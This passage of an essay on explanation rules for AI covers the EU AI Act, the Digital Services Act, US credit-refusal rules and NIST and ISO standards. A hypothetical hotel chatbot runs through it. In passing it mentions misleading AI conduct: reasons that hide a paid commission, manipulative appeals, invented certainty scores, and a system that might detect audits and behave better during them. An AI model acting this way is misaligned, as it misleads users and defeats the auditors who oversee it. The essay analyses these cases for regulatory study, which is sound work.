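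| 86 | People affected by certain high-risk decisions | An explanation of the decision | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 in practice |

Article 13 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring the kind of track record that would justify relying on a system. The Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including credit scoring and the selection of job applicants. A company that supplies a system for such a use must provide instructions that cover its accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, where applicable, how to explain its output. These instructions go to the bank or employer using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, and not to the person applying for the loan or job.

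The bank's staff may not be able to use them well either. The Act originally required companies to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. Since the Omnibus, they only have to support the development of that literacy and need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

Article 86 gives the applicant herself the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an anonymous guide for companies on agentliability-eu.pages.dev, notes that the right applies even if a person made the final decision with the system's help. This fills a gap in the GDPR, under which a bank might avoid explaining a score by having an employee approve it.

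The Omnibus left the date of Article 86 unchanged but postponed the rules it depends on, which classify systems as high-risk, to December 2027. Until then, it is hard to see which decisions the right in Article 86 could cover. Even after that, the new rules will not apply to many systems already on the market by that date unless their makers significantly change the design.

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act already requires chatbot providers to design their systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than the start of the interaction, unless this is obvious, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The aim, according to the guidelines, is to reduce deception, impersonation and manipulation, and to help people make informed decisions. The guidelines are not binding, and only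 the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The notice helps someone who might mistake a chatbot for a person. It would have done little for Allan Brooks or the users of spiral personas, who knew they were talking to an AI but needed to know whether its statements were true.

The guidelines require more disclosure from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for someone. The law firm William Fry reports in *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* that agents must also disclose on whose behalf they are acting. An agent could comply by stating that it works for a booking site, without mentioning which hotels pay the site to recommend them.

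### When a false reason is illegal manipulation

Article 5 bans some uses of AI outright, including certain manipulative and deceptive techniques. To fall under this ban, a system must do all of the following:

- use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and so materially distort their behaviour
- lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made
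- cause significant harm by doing so, or be reasonably likely to

A chatbot that persuades a traveller to choose a mediocre hotel by appealing to "our symbiosis" could meet the first three conditions and still be legal, because a disappointing stay is not significant harm. The result might be different if a chatbot used the same appeal to persuade someone to stop taking heart medication.

Even then, the company could argue that nobody had set out to manipulate the user, and that the model had learned to talk this way in training. That defence is weakened because the ban covers techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, but the company could still point to the word "purposefully" in the ban. In May 2026 the European Commission found it too early to assess how the bans were working, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

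### Rankings on online platforms

Another law, the EU's Digital Services Act, contains the rule that applies most directly to recommendations. Article 27 requires online platforms that use recommender systems to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria behind their suggestions and why some criteria matter more than others. If a platform lets users choose between rankings, it must make the choice easy to find. Small companies are exempt.

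This requires faithful reasons about the system as a whole. If the commission a hotel pays is one of the most significant criteria a booking platform uses, the platform's terms must include it. Regulators could check the listed criteria with an experiment like the one by Baig and colleagues on hotel recommendations.

Even if the platform accurately listed price, guest ratings and commission, the traveller still could not tell from the list which of them had put the Harbour first. She would also have to read the terms and conditions.

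It is doubtful whether Article 27 applies to a general chatbot. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information from its users and spreads it to the public at their request. A booking site that publishes hotels' own listings fits this definition, but a chatbot that answers one person in private does not clearly fit it. The Omnibus allows for AI systems that are part of a very large platform or search engine, or count as one themselves. A traveller may therefore have more protection when she asks a booking platform's assistant than when she asks a separate chatbot the same question.

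Ordinary consumer law fills some of the gap. EU rules on unfair commercial practices prohibit traders from misleading consumers about a product or hiding paid placement in search results. A chatbot that recommends a sponsor's flight without disclosing the payment may well break these rules. They suit false or sponsored advice that sells something, but they predate chatbots that give reasons, and they do not require traders to give any.

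### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle applicants to the specific principal reasons. A lender cannot just say that an applicant fell short of its internal standards or missed the required score.

The official commentary on Regulation B is unusually strict about the reasons a lender gives. They must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and they must include every principal reason. A similar rule for hotel advice would make it unlawful to praise the Harbour's location while omitting the payment that put it first.

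Even so, a simple score can have more than one honest explanation. The commentary lets lenders compare an applicant's points for each factor with the average of people who only just passed, or with the average of all applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 60:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of people who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 15 | 20 | 27 |
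| Existing debt | 10 | 22 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 12 | 18 | 16 |
| Total | 37 | 60 | 63 |

She loses the most points on debt when compared with people who just passed, but on income when compared with everyone (12 points in each case). Both methods describe the same calculation correctly, but they would lead her to work on different problems. A lender could list all the factors if there were only three. With hundreds, it has to choose which to list, and according to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

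The lender may also write "length of residence" in the notice without explaining whether the applicant's was too short or how much it counted. But if the lender used a credit report, she can check some of the information behind the refusal, because another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, entitles her to a free copy of the report and lets her dispute mistakes in it.

In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons for refusing credit. An agency can withdraw its guidance, but this duty would remain because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. Like the GDPR, these rules cover refusals and other decisions against an applicant, but not a chatbot's recommendation of a loan.

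### Voluntary standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out a broader test in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They are not legally binding, but they apply to any AI system:

- Explanation: the system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand them.
- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect why the system produced the output, or how it works.
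- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

A system can satisfy NIST's first principle with a bad explanation, because the principle sets no standard of quality. The nutrition app's "necessary for the algorithm" would satisfy it. NIST separates explanation accuracy, which is the same as faithfulness, from the accuracy of the answer. A system can give a wrong answer and correctly explain how it reached that answer.

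The knowledge limits principle requires a system to indicate when it cannot give an answer, which the legal rules above mostly do not require for ordinary users. NIST's example is a system that identifies birds. If someone gives it a picture of an apple, it should indicate that it found no bird, and if the bird is too blurred, that it cannot identify it. A chatbot that followed this principle would have declined to name Monica's car in the experiment on film details, and would have told Brooks that it had no means of reporting his conversation.

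The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical specification on explainability, ISO/IEC TS 6254, in 2025. Its public summary describes methods for meeting the different needs of developers, policymakers, end users and others over an AI system's life. The specification is a guide to choosing methods, so a company does not show that any particular explanation is true by citing it.

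### "Because it serves our symbiosis"

Suppose a chatbot tells the traveller, "I recommend this because it serves our symbiosis." The sentence has no agreed meaning and she cannot check it, yet most of these rules would leave it alone:

| Rule | Does it apply to the hotel recommendation? | What it would mean for the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | No, because she makes the decision | As the explanation of a credit refusal, it would fail |
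| AI Act, Article 13 | No, because this is not a high-risk use | None |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No, for the same reason | As the explanation of a high-risk decision, it would fail |
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Yes | Allowed, if she knows that she is talking to an AI |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Very unlikely without significant harm | Possibly illegal if it led to serious harm |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Only on an online platform | Allowed, if the terms list the real main criteria |
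| US credit rules | No | As a reason for refusing credit, it would be too vague |
| NIST's principles | Yes, but they are voluntary | It counts as an explanation, but fails the test of accuracy unless "symbiosis" affected the choice |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | As guidance | No direct consequence |

The strictest rules on reasons apply when an institution refuses someone something. When a chatbot gives ordinary advice, the only rule that clearly applies to every conversation is that people must be told they are talking to an AI. That rule doesn't require the chatbot's reasons to be true.

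### What a user would need

A better reason for the Harbour might read like this:

> I compared 14 hotels under $150. The Harbour is a five-minute walk from the station and has a guest rating of 8.7. Here are the prices, ratings and distances for all 14. If quiet mattered more to you than distance, I would have chosen the Linden. The Harbour pays us 15% commission, and the others pay between 10% and 18%. Last year, 71% of travellers who followed our advice in this city said the hotel suited them.

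The traveller can decide whether she cares about the distance, rating and price, but "the right choice for your trip" gives her no specific reason to disagree with. She also learns from the mention of the Linden what would have changed the result, which is the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested for CK.

With the list of all 14 hotels, she can confirm the walk on a map and look for a better hotel among the other 13. Checking has to be easy, since about half of the people in Liao and Sundar's experiment skipped an optional check that took one click.

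Seeing the commission alerts her to a conflict of interest, but disclosure alone is weak protection. In the bookshop experiment, the chatbot kept most of its influence despite labels and a warning. A range of commissions is more useful than the word "sponsored" because it shows her how much more the site earns by steering her to one hotel than to another.

The 71% figure reflects both errors and successes on the same kind of question in the same city. A company could also publish the figure separately for each kind of reason. If 80% of the hotels it recommended for their location suited people, compared with 60% of those it recommended for other reasons, the traveller would know how much more reliable the location-based recommendations were.

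None of this proves that the paragraph is faithful. A language model could write it after a separate program had picked the Harbour for its commission. An auditor could test this by sending the system 1,000 similar requests, with the Harbour paying extra commission in a random half. Suppose the system recommends the Harbour in 45% of the requests where it pays extra and 20% of the others. The gap of 25 points has a standard error of about three, so chance can't plausibly explain it. If the system's stated reasons never mentioned the commission, they would be leaving out a cause of its recommendations.

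The traveller cannot run this test, but she could rely on a published result, as a patient relies on trials of aspirin. The Omnibus gives the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, powers to request information and carry out inspections. The Office is the only supervisor for many chatbots that run on their maker's own model. But the AI Act does not require the reasons in ordinary advice to be faithful, so the Office has no such requirement to enforce.

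A reason about symbiosis could meet these requirements only if the word "symbiosis" were replaced with factors, evidence and a record. Keeping the word alongside them would add nothing she could use.

### Objections

Complying with these rules costs money. A $200,000 audit adds two cents to each recommendation for a company that makes 10 million of them, but $10 for one that makes 20,000. Strict rules could therefore drive out small companies and leave users with a few large ones. This is a good reason to limit audits to large services and to subjects such as health and money, much as the Digital Services Act exempts small platforms. Cost is a weak objection to disclosing a commission, though, because the company already knows what the commission is.

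Companies may also object that specific reasons would reveal trade secrets. The CJEU's answer to D&B applies here, since an explanation that a customer can understand does not need to include the formula. Auditors can test a recommender by changing its inputs, without seeing how it works inside. A competitor might do the same, or piece the formula together from enough explanations. But anyone can already send a public chatbot thousands of questions, so the explanations would make this only somewhat easier.

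A more serious problem is that disclosure can help businesses game the recommendations. If a chatbot revealed that it favours hotels with the word "quiet" in their descriptions, every hotel would add the word, whereas hotels could exploit a preference for low prices only by lowering their prices. Disclosure does the most damage to systems that rely on signals that are easy to fake. This gives companies a reason to use signals that are harder to fake, but it may make some useful ones worthless in the meantime.

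Companies could also game the requirements. If regulators only checked that reasons were specific, developers could train models to produce specific reasons whether or not they were true. The nutrition app's certainty scores were specific even though they were invented. Audits would make this harder, but a system might detect an audit and behave better during it. Auditors would therefore need to use accounts that look like ordinary customers' accounts.

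In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues raised the more basic objection that people often demand more transparency from machines than from one another. We don't expect a judge to describe her brain activity, and much of what goes into a human decision is hidden even from the person who makes it. We accept reasons as an explanation, and Zerilli and his colleagues thought the same kind of explanation should usually be enough for a machine.

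They are right about demands to see every step of a computation. The CJEU similarly held that describing all the steps would not help CK. The stocking shoppers also show that the reasons people give may not be the real reasons for their choices.

Most of the requirements above cover things that a careful customer would also want to know from a human travel agent, such as the options considered, the commission and how satisfied earlier customers were. None of them requires seeing inside the system. Only the test of faithfulness sets a higher standard for the chatbot, and that is reasonable because the test is practical. Testers can ask a chatbot for the same advice 1,000 times in an afternoon, with one detail changed and no memory of the earlier attempts, and a bias they find may be affecting millions of people at once. Customers can't test a travel agent this way, so they have to rely on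 her reputation and on rules about conflicts of interest.
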